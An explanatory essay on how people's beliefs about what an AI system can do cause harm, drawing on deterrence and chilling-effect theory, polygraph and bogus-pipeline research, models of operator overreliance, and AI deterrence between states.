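# Harm from what people believe an AI system can do

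## What perceived capability is and three ways it does harm

Perceived capability is what a group of people believes an AI system can do. People act on these beliefs. For example, workers guard their faces near a camera, a detective trusts a match, and a company pays for a hiring tool. These acts can cause harm whether the system works well, badly or not at all. The problem comes up most in surveillance, lie detection and hiring, where the people involved can rarely check how well the system works.

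A hypothetical example isolates the role of belief. A company mounts an empty plastic box on the wall of an open-plan office and labels it "AI emotion detection".

The staff react within a day. One woman smiles whenever she passes the box. A man whose father is ill takes his phone calls in the stairwell, and two colleagues stop grumbling about the rota at their desks. Their manager expects an alert if anybody on the team is in distress. No alert comes, so she concludes that morale is good and cancels the yearly staff survey. The director who bought the box on a salesman's word tells the board that the firm now monitors wellbeing. A job candidate reads the label in the waiting area and spends her interview watching her expression. A courier assumes the box is a joke, which is correct in this case but would be a mistake if the box worked.

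### The terms

Actual capability is what a system does when somebody tests it under its real conditions of use, so the empty box has none. The conditions matter because a system can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) describes a hypothetical program that has no grasp of sentiment but scores well on a sentiment test made of film reviews, because it identifies the film, looks up the average rating online and answers accordingly. Its score would not predict how it handles customer complaints.

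Perceived capability is always a particular person's belief. The manager, the woman who smiles and the courier each believe something different about the same box. First-hand experience doesn't necessarily correct the belief. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They worked 19% more slowly with the tools, and afterwards they still believed that they had saved time. Coding tools have improved enormously since then, but these professionals were wrong about whether the tools sped up or slowed down their own work.

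A subject is a person the system watches, scores or judges. An operator is a person who acts on the system's output, such as a detective, recruiter or teacher. One person can be both, like the manager, who waits for alerts and also walks past the box.

A false positive occurs when a system flags someone it should not, and a false negative occurs when it misses someone it should flag. The base rate is how common the condition is among the people tested, and it strongly affects how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose the company replaces the empty box with a device that flags 90% of distressed people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The company has 1,000 employees and 20 of them are distressed, a base rate of 2%. The device flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2. It also flags 49 of the other 980. It is right about 949 of the 1,000 employees, so the vendor can truthfully print "95% accurate"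 on the label, yet only 18 of its 67 flags (27%) point to a distressed person. With a base rate of 20%, 82% of the same device's flags would be correct. A manager who reads "95% accurate" as "95% of flags are right" overrates the device, even though the label is true.

### Three meanings of "harm regardless of accuracy"

People who worry about such systems often say that they do harm regardless of accuracy. The phrase can mean three things:

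- **(A)** The harm occurs whether the tool is accurate or not. Staff who mask their feelings under the empty box would mask them under a perfect detector too.
- **(B)** The harm needs belief to exceed accuracy. An operator acts on a wrong match because she takes it for a right one.
- **(C)** The harm comes from believing too little, or from suspecting AI where there is none. A manager ignores a correct alert, or an editor rejects an essay because it "sounds like ChatGPT" when the author wrote every word.

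The empty box makes (A) and (B) easy to confuse, because everyone who fears it also overrates it. One way to separate them is to imagine replacing the box with a detector that never errs and ask whether the harm remains. The man would still go to the stairwell to make his calls, so that harm is type (A). The manager would no longer be falsely reassured, because the alert would come, so that harm is type (B). In (C), "AI where there is none" refers to the suspicion that a person used AI to do their work, not to fear of an empty box.

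**What people believe an AI system can do may harm them however accurate the system is.** Companies sell employers emotion AI, software they say can infer feelings from faces, voices, text or bodily signals. In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023), Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues asked 395 US adults open-ended questions about what it would mean for them at work. About 30 people (7.6%) wrote that they would change their behaviour to suit the system. One would "fake a smile". Another, who is disabled, expected to spend a "massive amount of energy masking", even alone in the office. These are predictions about a hypothetical workplace, and Corvite and colleagues caution that nobody can know whether people would follow through. The 7.6% counts only people who happened to raise the subject, so it is a poor estimate of how many would do it.

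Smaller interview studies include people who have actually been monitored. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 US workers, six of whom knew their employer used emotion AI on them, and concluded that workers may put on the expected emotions to keep their real ones private. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a British study of homes with AI-driven devices, a domestic worker said of being monitored that "you're not entirely yourself".

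Corvite and colleagues argue that better technology could make things worse for these people, since a more accurate reading of someone's mood invades their privacy more and gives them more reason to hide. About half of their respondents (50.9%) raised privacy. But 36% worried that employers would accept wrong readings at face value, and a more accurate system would give them less to fear if they believed it had improved. So type (A) harm need not fall as accuracy rises, though some of it may. Nobody in the survey experienced the technology before and after an improvement, so the claim rests on people's stated reasons.

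**Harm from a gap between belief and accuracy.** Type (B) does depend on accuracy, and a simple model shows how. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe a worker who can hand a task to an AI and then decide how hard to check the result. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI gets the task right, $V$ the worker's gain from catching and redoing a failed task, $\phi(s)$ the chance that checking effort $s$ catches an error, and $c(s)$ the cost of that effort. The worker picks $s$ to maximise

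$$(1-p)\,V\,\phi(s) - c(s).$$

The benefit of checking is proportional to $1-p$, the AI's error rate. A real worker does not know $p$ and has to rely on a belief about it. Someone who believes that the AI never errs expects checking to take effort and bring no benefit, so they never check.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with an AI that is right 65% of the time and a worker who is right 75% of the time unaided. The worker scores 0.5 on their scale of efficiency and 1 on their scale of checking skill. If she knows the AI's true accuracy, their formula predicts that she catches 58% of its errors and the finished work is right 80% of the time. If she believes the AI is right 90% of the time, she catches 21% of the errors and the work is right 70% of the time. If she believes it is right 95% of the time, she stops checking and the work is right 65% of the time, which is worse than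 the 75% she achieves alone. If the AI's true accuracy then rises to 95% and her belief stays the same, she still doesn't check, but only 5 tasks in 100 fail instead of 35. Type (B) harm shrinks because her belief is now correct.

That conclusion assumes that the belief stays fixed while the system improves, but the belief may change too. In Qi and Wang's model, a person with limited time chooses between putting more effort into each project and taking on more projects. If she overrates the AI, she withdraws effort too fast, and over a certain range a larger and more capable system reduces their total output, which is the "scaling paradox" of the paper's title. So as accuracy improves, type (B) falls if the belief stays fixed, but can rise for a while if the belief grows faster than the system's ability. Both papers are theoretical and don't estimate how often either outcome occurs.

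Type (B) harm is also harder to identify in real workplaces because an unchecked error is, by itself, weak evidence that the operator overestimated the AI. Huang and colleagues find that some workers check too little even when they know exactly how good the AI is, because checking takes effort and most of the loss from a failure falls on their employer.

**Harm from too little belief, or from suspicion.** In Qi and Wang's model, people who underrate the AI still gain as the system improves, but more slowly, because they put effort into work it would have done well. Their employer can profit from the extra care. A possible real case is a call centre where staff had an AI assistant that classified customers' emotions. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) reports that they largely ignored the classifier, based on interviews with 13 employees at one site,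 without usage logs. Whether the staff lost anything also depends on how good the classifier was, since ignoring a bad tool is sensible.

There is more evidence for the suspicion half of type (C). Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, coined the term "perceptual harms" for unequal treatment of social groups that results when people appear to have used AI, whether or not they did. In three online experiments, they showed participants press releases supposedly written by freelancers, varied the freelancers' names and photographs, and asked whether each had used AI, how good the writing was and whether to hire the person. Freelancers suspected of using AI consistently got lower ratings and fewer hiring recommendations. Some groups drew more suspicion than others (men in one experiment, foreign nationals in another), but the experiments found no difference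 between groups in ratings or hiring. The names were assigned at random, but participants formed their own suspicions, so some may have suspected AI because they already thought the writing was poor.

It is hard to be certain that an accusation of AI authorship is false, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) reports two clear cases. Among 863 low-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers, 38 were scored as accusing a book of AI authorship. Two of those 38 were about books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer wrote that most of the book was "either AI generated" or something like it, and the other thought the book read as if copied from ChatGPT. These two reviews show that the mistake happens, but they are too few to show much about how common it is. Dibia found no sign that the accused books ranked lower than others on the bestseller lists.

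The harm to individuals can be much greater. Chinese communities that commission anime-style art have invented a drawing bet called the "AI duidu". An accuser challenges an artist to draw something new on a livestream, and the community votes on whether the disputed picture involved AI. Both sides often put money with an intermediary, and the payout can be two or three times the price of the commission. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 participants, only three of whom were accused artists. One of the three, whose case was cancelled, later reported cyberbullying to the police. A live drawing can show that an artist has the skill, but it cannot prove how she made an earlier picture, so an honest artist may risk her money and reputation and still lose. Some of the accused may have used AI.

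### The four forms of harm

Four forms of harm recur in the research. A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful acts because they fear surveillance or punishment. Overclaiming is stating that a system can do more than the evidence shows. Deterrence occurs when people hold back from a forbidden act because they expect detection and punishment, and it becomes a problem when it rests on reputation alone. A credulous operator accepts a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. The table gives an example of each in the office with the box.

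| | (A) At any accuracy | (B) Belief exceeds accuracy | (C) Too little belief, or false suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilling effect | Staff hide their moods and stop grumbling | Staff fear powers that no such device has | Writers drop a polished style that might look like AI |
| Overclaiming | The label alone makes staff hide | The director pays for nothing; the manager relies on it | Once fooled, the firm distrusts a tool that works |
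| Deterrence by reputation | Honest staff carry the unease too | The firm drops other safeguards | A doubter misbehaves in front of a working detector |
| Credulous operator | – | The manager acts on a false positive, or on silence | The opposite fault: she ignores a correct alert |

Chilling effects belong mostly to (A), and overclaiming and credulous operators mostly to (B). Deterrence is harder to classify. An empty box can stop theft, for reasons that models of deterrence explain, and an employer may count that as a benefit, but it lasts only as long as people believe the box works.

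Overclaiming often leads to the other three. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype as performance claims, capability narratives or system descriptions that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support, and argues that it exposes the public to dangerous systems. One of her examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside audit found that it missed most cases and raised many false alarms, despite its developer's claims. Buyers readily accept such claims when they assume that an AI system on the market must work. People sometimes believe in an AI system's abilities with hardly any persuasion. Participants in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) rated AI predictions about their own behaviour as valid, reliable and useful, although the predictions were entirely fictitious.

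### Why an accuracy figure misses type (A)

To measure accuracy, a tester gives the system cases with known answers and counts how many it gets right, so each person in the test is recorded as a hit or an error. The woman who smiles at the box would probably count as a hit, because a face reader would report a smiling face and she is smiling. The count leaves out how smiling affects her. Two offices could install the same device, labeled 95% accurate, and differ widely in how many people hide from it. People also hide from the empty box, which has no accuracy score.

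Masking can also make a detector less accurate in the office than it was in testing. A detector that did well on volunteers with no reason to pretend may do badly on employees who have one.

Finding type (A) harm requires studying the people as well as the machine, and comparing how they behave when they believe in the system with how they, or others like them, behave when they do not. Some of the evidence is theoretical, and some comes from experiments with sham machines, with people whom an AI assesses, and with people who judge others with an AI's help. The rest comes from field data on web reading and exam cheating, surveys and interviews, case reports from police and prosecutors, and regulators' records.

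## Theories of why belief in a machine's powers changes behaviour

Deterrence theory, which comes from the economics of crime, gives the simplest account of why an empty box on a wall can change what people do. A person who is thinking of breaking a rule compares what she would gain with the punishment she expects. Let $G$ be the gain, $F$ the penalty, and $q$ the chance, as she sees it, that the system catches her. If she keeps the gain either way, she refrains when

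$$qF > G.$$

Whether a system deters someone depends on the detection rate he believes it has, not its real rate. Take an employee who could gain 100 by padding his expenses and would face a penalty of 500 if caught. The company's software catches 2% of padded claims. If he knows that, he expects to lose 10, so he pads. If he believes it catches 30%, he expects to lose 150 and stays honest. He stops padding once he believes the rate is above 20%. Without the false belief, the company would have to catch more than ten times as many claims or raise the penalty above 5,000 to deter him, and either would cost much more than spreading a rumour.

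### Lawful acts

In 1978 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer applied this reasoning to lawful speech. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) describes his account as still the main basis for how lawyers understand chilling effects. Suppose a woman wants to publish a lawful post that is worth 50 to her. She thinks there is a 1% chance that a monitoring system will flag it by mistake, and a flag would cost her 10,000, perhaps because she would lose her job. Her expected loss from a mistaken flag is 100, so she keeps quiet, even though she believes the system is right about 99% of lawful posts. Any believed error rate above 0.5% would silence her.

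On this model, innocent people fear false positives, so if they come to believe that the system never makes mistakes, their expected loss from posting falls to zero and they post. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detection for the US Department of Energy, contains the same argument about screening employees: the more accurate people think a test is, the more it deters those with something to hide and the more it reassures everybody else. An exaggerated accuracy claim could therefore make honest people bolder, so overclaiming may not always add to the chilling effect.

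The argument fails when the system is meant to detect the lawful act. A worker who grumbles about the rota while an emotion detector monitors her fears a correct reading. Suppose grumbling benefits her by 50 and her manager's displeasure would harm her by 200. If she thinks the detector picks up 10% of grumbles, she expects a harm of 20 and carries on, but if she thinks it picks up 90%, she expects a harm of 180 and stops. The more accurate she believes the detector is, the stronger the chilling effect.

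A system can frighten people even when it is accurate. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, an essay on Schneier on Security, describes a Beijing camera system that correctly recognised Lao Duan, whom the authorities had blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. A billboard at the intersection then displayed his face, name and ID number with a message calling him untrustworthy. The essay extends this concern to illegal acts that society later accepts. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana use became legal in many places partly because people had experimented with them while they were illegal, and near-perfect enforcement would have prevented that.

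Believing that a tool is perfect also gives little comfort to people who are unsure what counts as a violation. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by participants in the National Research Council's study, gives the example of a screening question about whether an employee ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Someone who once had a careless conversation over lunch may not know the true answer, so even a flawless lie detector would not help her.

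### How a bluff wears out

A reputation for catching people is hard to keep if the system rarely does. Suppose that another employee hears about the expenses software and gives even odds to two possibilities: that it catches 30% of padded claims, or that it catches 2%. He pads five claims and nothing happens. Five escapes in a row have a probability of $0.7^5 = 0.17$ if the rate is 30% and $0.98^5 = 0.90$ if it is 2%. By Bayes' rule, his belief in the 30% rate falls to

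$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.17}{0.5 \times 0.17 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 16\%.$$

At the true rate of 2%, nine in ten people who try this five times will escape every time and reach the same conclusion.

But he has to pad a claim first. If he gives the 30% detection rate even odds, his average estimate is 16%, so he expects to lose 80 for a gain of 100, and he goes ahead. A more nervous colleague puts the chance of the 30% rate at 70%. Her average estimate is 21.6%, so she expects to lose 108 and refrains. Since she never pads a claim, she never sees one go undetected, and her belief stays at 70% unless she gets other evidence. The software therefore stops deterring the people most willing to test it but still deters the rest.

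The woman with the lawful post is in an even worse position. Suppose she thinks a false-flag rate of 1% and a rate of 0.1% are equally likely. She expects to lose 55 by posting, so she stays silent and gets no feedback either. Even if she did post, she would learn very slowly, because a false flag is unlikely at either rate. Five untroubled posts would lower her belief in the 1% rate only from 50% to 49%. She would need about 186 to lower it to 16%, the level the expenses cheat reached after five. The chill on lawful speech can therefore outlast the deterrence of violators, because people who hold back get no feedback and those who do post learn little about rare disasters from each post.

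Both effects shrink if people talk to each other. A colleague who posts freely and suffers nothing is evidence that posting is safe, although she is weaker evidence to people who think she is better protected than they are.

Some data on real offenders fit the learning story. Schubert and Mulvey, in *On Deterrence*, report that young offenders raised their estimate of the risk by about 5% per arrest on average, and lowered it when they offended without consequences. In the example above, a single detection moves the expenses cheat much further, from 50% to 94%, partly because he considers only two possible rates and real people consider many. We therefore don't know how fast a real bluff decays, only that it does. Authorities can slow the decay by keeping the chance of detection uncertain. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, suggest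 that this ambiguity may deter by raising the perceived risk. It would also affect people who have done nothing wrong.

### Lie detectors that work because people believe in them

The fullest treatment of belief as a tool concerns the polygraph, which records bodily responses such as breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's committee distinguished validity from utility, which defenders of the polygraph often treat as the same. A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, here deception, and has utility if using it brings results such as admissions, fewer security violations or public confidence. Because utility depends on what people believe, the committee concluded that a test is "likely to exhibit utility, whether or not it is valid" if people think that it will probably expose a liar and that the consequences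 will be serious. The committee compared this to a burglar who avoids a house because of a bogus alarm sticker in the window.

The committee pointed out that a technique may deter examinees even if they think it is worthless, provided they expect their employer to treat the results as real. Similarly, a job applicant who thinks face-reading software is nonsense still has good reason to smile at it if the recruiter trusts it. In the deterrence condition, $q$ is the chance of punishment, and an operator who believes in the machine can keep that chance high even if the machine doesn't work.

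A polygraph's usefulness in getting admissions is easily mistaken for validity as a lie detector. The FBI gave about 27,000 polygraph tests to job applicants between 1994 and 2001 and judged more than 5,800 of the results deceptive. In almost 4,000 of those cases the applicant had admitted something, and fewer than 1,800 rested on a reading of the chart. The admissions are poor evidence that the charts reveal anything, because people also make admissions to inert machines that they believe are lie detectors, in experiments that psychologists call the bogus pipeline.

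The committee did not conclude that a convincing bluff is good policy. It found no direct scientific research on whether polygraphs deter anyone in the field, so its evidence for their utility was indirect. It heard anecdotes, including one about John Walker, a retired US Navy officer who pleaded guilty in 1985 to spying for the Soviet Union. His handlers had reportedly told him to refuse any promotion to a post that required a polygraph test. If the story is true, the polygraph kept him out of some posts but did not stop him from spying.

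The bluff can also lead innocent people to confess. In one experiment cited by the committee, 17% of participants admitted to a minor theft they had not committed after seeing a "strong response" on a bogus polygraph. Someone who believes the machine is infallible may start to doubt her own memory or decide that denial is pointless. The deterrence model does not account for this, because in that model an innocent person who trusts the machine has nothing to fear. In practice, her trust reassures her only until the machine wrongly indicates that she is lying.

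The committee worried more about complacency. Some agencies gave new employees who had passed a polygraph the same access to classified material as everybody else before their background checks were complete. To show the danger, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than any real one. If the threshold for failing is high enough to spare most innocent people, 41 employees fail, including 2 spies, and the other 8 spies pass. Yet according to *The Limits of the Polygraph*, many intelligence and law enforcement officials believed that the tests then in use would catch most spies.

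A useful bluff thus requires potential spies to think that the polygraph works while security officials know that it mostly doesn't. But the officials are potential examinees too, as the committee noted, and they hear the same claims, so it would be difficult to keep the two groups' beliefs different for years. The committee also expected the bluff to become less effective, since evidence that a technique lacks validity would in the long run "surely undercut its utility".

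### Watching without a threat

Deterrence theory needs a penalty that people fear, while a different tradition starts from the experience of being visible. In the late eighteenth century the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a prison with a ring of cells around a central watchtower. A guard in the tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners cannot see whether a guard is there, so an empty tower works as well as a staffed one provided the prisoners don't know it is empty.

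A deterrence theorist could agree so far, since the prisoner behaves because he might be punished. Michel Foucault went further in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He thought that a person who lives under possible observation for long enough begins to supervise himself out of habit, without calculating the risk of punishment. Foucault also emphasised that surveillance produces behaviour as well as preventing it, for example by making soldiers stand straighter and pupils sit still.

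Penney's conformity theory adds social psychology to that idea. Penney, a legal scholar at York University in Toronto, set the theory out in the 2022 article and expanded it in a book, *Chilling Effects* (2025). He argues that people who are unsure how to act, and who know that somebody may be watching, tend to do what they think others would do. Chilled people therefore say conventional things as well as falling silent. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, gives the example of a crowded bus stop where people form a line though no law requires one. Someone standing outside the line accepts boarding last, because pushing in would earn him a scolding.

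Penney argues against deterrence theory partly because people are bad at the calculation it requires. They seldom know the law, and one review he cites found the effects of deterrence to be "modest to negligible". He also points to behaviour that changed when people faced no obvious legal penalty, such as the fall in readership of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because most of that research is about whether criminal penalties deter crime, and the theory requires only a rough sense that something might go badly wrong. The Wikipedia result counts against a theory in which people fear prosecution, but much less against one in which they fear ending up on a list. Penney seems to accept some of this. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of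 Censorship*, he called deterrence theory "largely weakened, not fully discredited", and his own example of a chilled reader was someone who worries about "a list or a dragnet".

In the interview, Penney says that observation, uncertainty, personalisation, and the power or authority of whoever is watching all deepen a chill. Under his theory, a vague statute would chill people least, general surveillance more, and a threat addressed to one person most. He tested scenarios of each kind in an online survey published in 2017 and found that order. He then drew a "chilling effects curve" that rises with personalisation, and proposed using it to predict chills elsewhere.

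The curve is weak evidence for the conformity theory. It is a quadratic fitted to three levels of personalisation, and a quadratic can pass exactly through any three averages. Participants were also answering about imagined situations. Deterrence theory predicts the same order, because a letter with your name on it raises your estimate of the chance that you will be punished. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (Penney, 2025) describes a case that fits either theory, that of the New York activist Derrick Ingram. Dozens of police officers surrounded his flat in 2020 after the department had used facial recognition in its investigation, and he later toned down his campaigning and turned down what he called a dream job. He had good reason to fear another visit, but turning down the job did nothing to reduce that risk, and he attributed that decision to psychological strain.

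Better tests would change one thing at a time. The table gives what each theory implies for an office with a camera.

| What changes | Deterrence | Foucault's panopticon | Penney's conformity theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff learn that the camera is a dummy | Old behaviour returns | Habits persist for a while | Some conformity remains, since a mere reminder of being watched can prompt it |
| Staff become sure that it never flags lawful acts | The chill on lawful acts ends | Little change | The chill shrinks, as uncertainty falls, but observation sustains some of it |
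| Staff learn that most colleagues complain openly | No change, unless they infer that complaining is safe | Little change | They complain more |
| Staff have an act available that is odd but carries no penalty | They do it freely | They avoid it | They avoid it |

The third row is the most informative because deterrence and conformity theory make different predictions there, even though the camera has not changed. An experimenter would have to state the penalty explicitly so that news about colleagues did not also change the penalty people expect.

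Some evidence bears on the first row. In "watching eyes" experiments, people who see a picture of eyes sometimes act more generously or honestly, although they know that a picture can't see them. This is hard to explain by deterrence alone. However, Penney acknowledges that more recent studies and a meta-analysis cast doubt on the effect in some contexts, while others confirm it for lying and for donation games. The observation that would most clearly distinguish the theories is therefore unreliable.

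The theories also imply different remedies. If people are making a calculation, an employer can reduce the chilling effect by publishing the true error rate and limiting the consequences of a flag. If they are conforming, those measures will help only partly, and the employer may have to take the camera down. Both processes probably operate, and Penney expects a combination of the two to work best where surveillance targets particular people.

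### Operators who misjudge the tool

Operators have no penalty to fear from the machine, but their beliefs change behaviour through a similar calculation. Qi and Wang, whose "scaling paradox" is the possibility that a better AI lowers the output of someone who overrates it, model a worker with $C$ hours to spend. Each project takes $t_0$ hours to set up. An AI of scale $s$ then attempts it and succeeds with probability $1-e^{-\alpha s}$, where $\alpha$ measures how well scale turns into performance on this kind of task. The worker reviews the output for $t$ hours and repairs a failure with probability $1-e^{-t}$. The expected number of successful projects is

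$$\left(1-e^{-\alpha s - t}\right)\frac{C}{t+t_0}.$$

The worker can look up $s$, since it roughly corresponds to the model version. She has to guess $\alpha$, and she uses that guess to choose $t$.

Suppose a worker has 100 hours and each project takes one hour to set up. Without AI, she does best by spending about 1.15 hours on each project after set-up, which yields 32 successes. With an AI that is right 29% of the time, and knowing that rate, she reviews each output for 37 minutes and gets 38 successes. If she instead believes the AI is right half the time, she stops reviewing, because starting another project looks at least as productive as checking the last one. She then completes 100 projects and 29 succeed, fewer than she managed alone. If the AI really were right half the time, the same behaviour would yield 50 successes. Her error does damage only when the AI's accuracy is in a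 middle range, high enough to tempt her to skip review but too low to justify it.

Experience may not correct a person's mistaken beliefs about an AI system. Qi and Wang point out that AI systems change every few months and perform differently from task to task, so what people learn about them goes out of date. They also note that decision-makers typically find out whether a machine was right only when they follow its advice. A recruiter who always overrides a hiring tool never learns how the candidates it recommended would have done, and one who always follows it never learns about the candidates it rejected.

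Employers can try to correct workers' beliefs about an AI, which Qi and Wang call perception alignment, or make workers bear part of the cost of using it. In their model, correcting beliefs is particularly valuable when workers overrate the AI.

### Deterrence between states

Governments also act on what they think a rival's AI can do, and overestimating it can provoke them rather than restrain them. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, a policy research organisation, explored this in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), which drew on workshops with experts on AI and nuclear security. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to strike back after an attack, and countries protect that ability by hiding missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. If a government believes that a rival's AI can track its launchers, it may build more weapons, put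 them on higher alert, or feel pressure to fire first in a crisis, even if the tracking system doesn't work. Geist and Lohn concluded that the effect of AI on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on adversaries' perceptions as on what the systems can do.

A bluff of this sort doesn't wear off the way the expenses software's effect does. A cheat can test the software with a small claim, but a government can't fully test whether its launchers are visible without a nuclear war. Exercises and espionage provide some evidence, but a cautious government will tend to assume the worst. The workshops gathered expert judgement about the years up to 2040, so this is a reasoned warning, not a measured effect.

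In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence aimed at AI development itself. They argue that a state close to building AI far more capable than humans would threaten its rivals so gravely that they would sabotage the project, first covertly, for example with cyberattacks on training runs, and in the extreme by bombing data centres. A state that expects this should not make a bid for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the strategic situation.

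Under the deterrence condition, a state holds back when the believed chance of sabotage, times the damage, exceeds what it hopes to gain. That chance depends on a second belief, the rival's estimate of how far the project has got. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), criticises the proposal because rivals can get this estimate wrong. They can count chips and watch data centres go up, but those signs can miss an advance that comes from better algorithms or make an ordinary project look alarming. A missed advance would let a dangerous project through, and a false alarm could start a conflict over a harmless one. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), adds that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas progress in AI is gradual with no obvious line to cross, and that sabotage might only delay a determined state.

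Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated part of this. They recommend that states spell out which actions would trigger which response, build data centres away from cities, and agree to inspections. Inspections would make rival states' beliefs more accurate, which helps a state whose project is harmless. A state that is ahead has an interest in keeping those beliefs inaccurate. So does a company that tells investors it will reach superintelligence within two years, and foreign intelligence services can read the same announcement.

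## Experiments with machines that do nothing

When a company installs a working monitoring system, its staff start to believe in it at about the same time as it starts to catch people, so if their behavior changes, nobody can tell which of the two caused it. An experimenter can separate the two causes with a sham system, a device or program that she presents as working although it does nothing relevant. If she gives the sham to a random half of her participants and the two halves then behave differently, the machine's abilities cannot be the reason.

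*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two uses of a sham system. Researchers can compare it with no system to see what belief does, or with a working system to see what the system adds beyond belief, as drug trials do with a sugar pill. The experiments below all make the first comparison, so they can show that belief acts on its own, but not whether people would react differently to a machine that worked.

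Even in an experiment with a sham machine, wires and an attentive experimenter can affect people whatever they think of the machine, and participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to see and act accordingly. A positive result also doesn't necessarily show harm, since people may not act on what they expect of a machine, and their actions may not harm anybody.

### The bogus pipeline

Around 1970 the psychologist Harold Sigall wanted to know whether white Americans' prejudice against black people had really declined as much as surveys reported, or whether people had learned to hide it. In 1971 he and Edward Jones described a way to find out, which they called "a direct pipeline to the soul (or some nearby location)". Psychologists know it as the bogus pipeline. The details vary, but it usually has three steps:

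1. The experimenter introduces a machine and claims that it can detect lies or measure attitudes. It measures nothing.
2. She makes the claim convincing. Often she wires the participant up and runs a few rigged demonstrations in which the machine seems to know the answers. In some versions she only explains how the machine will check what people say.
3. The participant answers the real questions, either attached to the machine or expecting it to check the answers later. Some experimenters instead ask him to predict what the machine will show.

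*Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined the results of 31 such studies. In about two thirds of them, people gave less flattering accounts of themselves when they believed in the machine. The average effect was d = 0.41, with a confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.49. Here d is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.41 means that about 66% of people with the sham machine give a less flattering answer than the average person without it, compared with 50% if the machine had no effect.

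The effect seems to depend on people having something they would rather hide. For example, it occurs with racist beliefs, cheating and sexual behaviour. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley, in *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity*, pooled the studies on smoking and found that more people described themselves as frequent smokers under the bogus pipeline than in an ordinary questionnaire.

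Psychologists usually take the less flattering answer to be the truer one, and for smoking that is plausible. They are less sure why people give it. Participants may want to avoid being caught in a lie, or they may think harder about their answers. Fran Cherry and colleagues noticed that some participants were confused about what was real, and suspected that the technique created socially desirable answers instead of removing them. Someone told that an impressive machine can detect his prejudices might report some to match what he expects it to show. There is seldom an outside record of people's attitudes to check their answers against.

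### A lie detector said to be 75% accurate

Experimenters had always presented the machine as close to infallible, and critics of the polygraph assumed that it relied on the same exaggeration to extract admissions. Elizabeth Elliott, Vincent Egan and Don Grubin of the University of Nottingham tested that assumption in a 2017 article in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment*.

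The researchers put students into groups that competed to win £500 for a charity. One task was a list of anagrams to solve in order, and the third had no solution, so nobody could honestly get past it. Each group included a confederate, somebody secretly working for the researchers. While the experimenter was out of the room, the confederate told the others that he or she had skipped the third anagram to raise the group's score. About four weeks later the students came back one at a time, and the experimenter asked whether they or anyone in their group had cheated. She questioned some students without a machine. She told the others that they would be tested with a polygraph, which she described as nearly 100% accurate to some and 75% accurate to the rest. She then attached them to parts of a real polygraph and showed them a fabricated screen on which it appeared to catch a deliberate lie.

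Of the 42 students questioned without a machine, 15 (36%) disclosed the cheating, compared with 37 of 49 (76%) with the "75%" machine and 43 of 50 (86%) with the "100%" machine. Even the more modest claim clearly increased disclosure. The difference between the two machines was not statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the data fit anything from a slight advantage for the "75%" machine to an advantage of about 26 percentage points for the "100%" machine.

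Under deterrence theory, the gap might be small. Lowering the believed chance of exposure from 100% to 75% changes the decision only for students who value hiding between 75% and 100% as much as they would mind being exposed, and there may not be many of them.

Expecting the test also affected the students' answers much more than hearing its result. Twenty-one students denied any cheating when questioned in front of a machine. The experimenter told all of them that they had failed the test and asked again, and only two changed their answer.

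The researchers never asked the students how accurate they thought the machine was, and the "75%" machine made no mistakes in the demonstration, which may have made it seem more accurate than its label. Every group contained a cheat, so nobody was innocent, and the experiment cannot show whether the machine would also have extracted false admissions. The journal's publisher represents polygraph examiners, and Grubin was an associate editor of the journal. He and his colleagues concluded that examiners don't need false claims of accuracy to obtain disclosures. That may be right, but it concerns what the National Research Council calls the polygraph's utility, not its validity.

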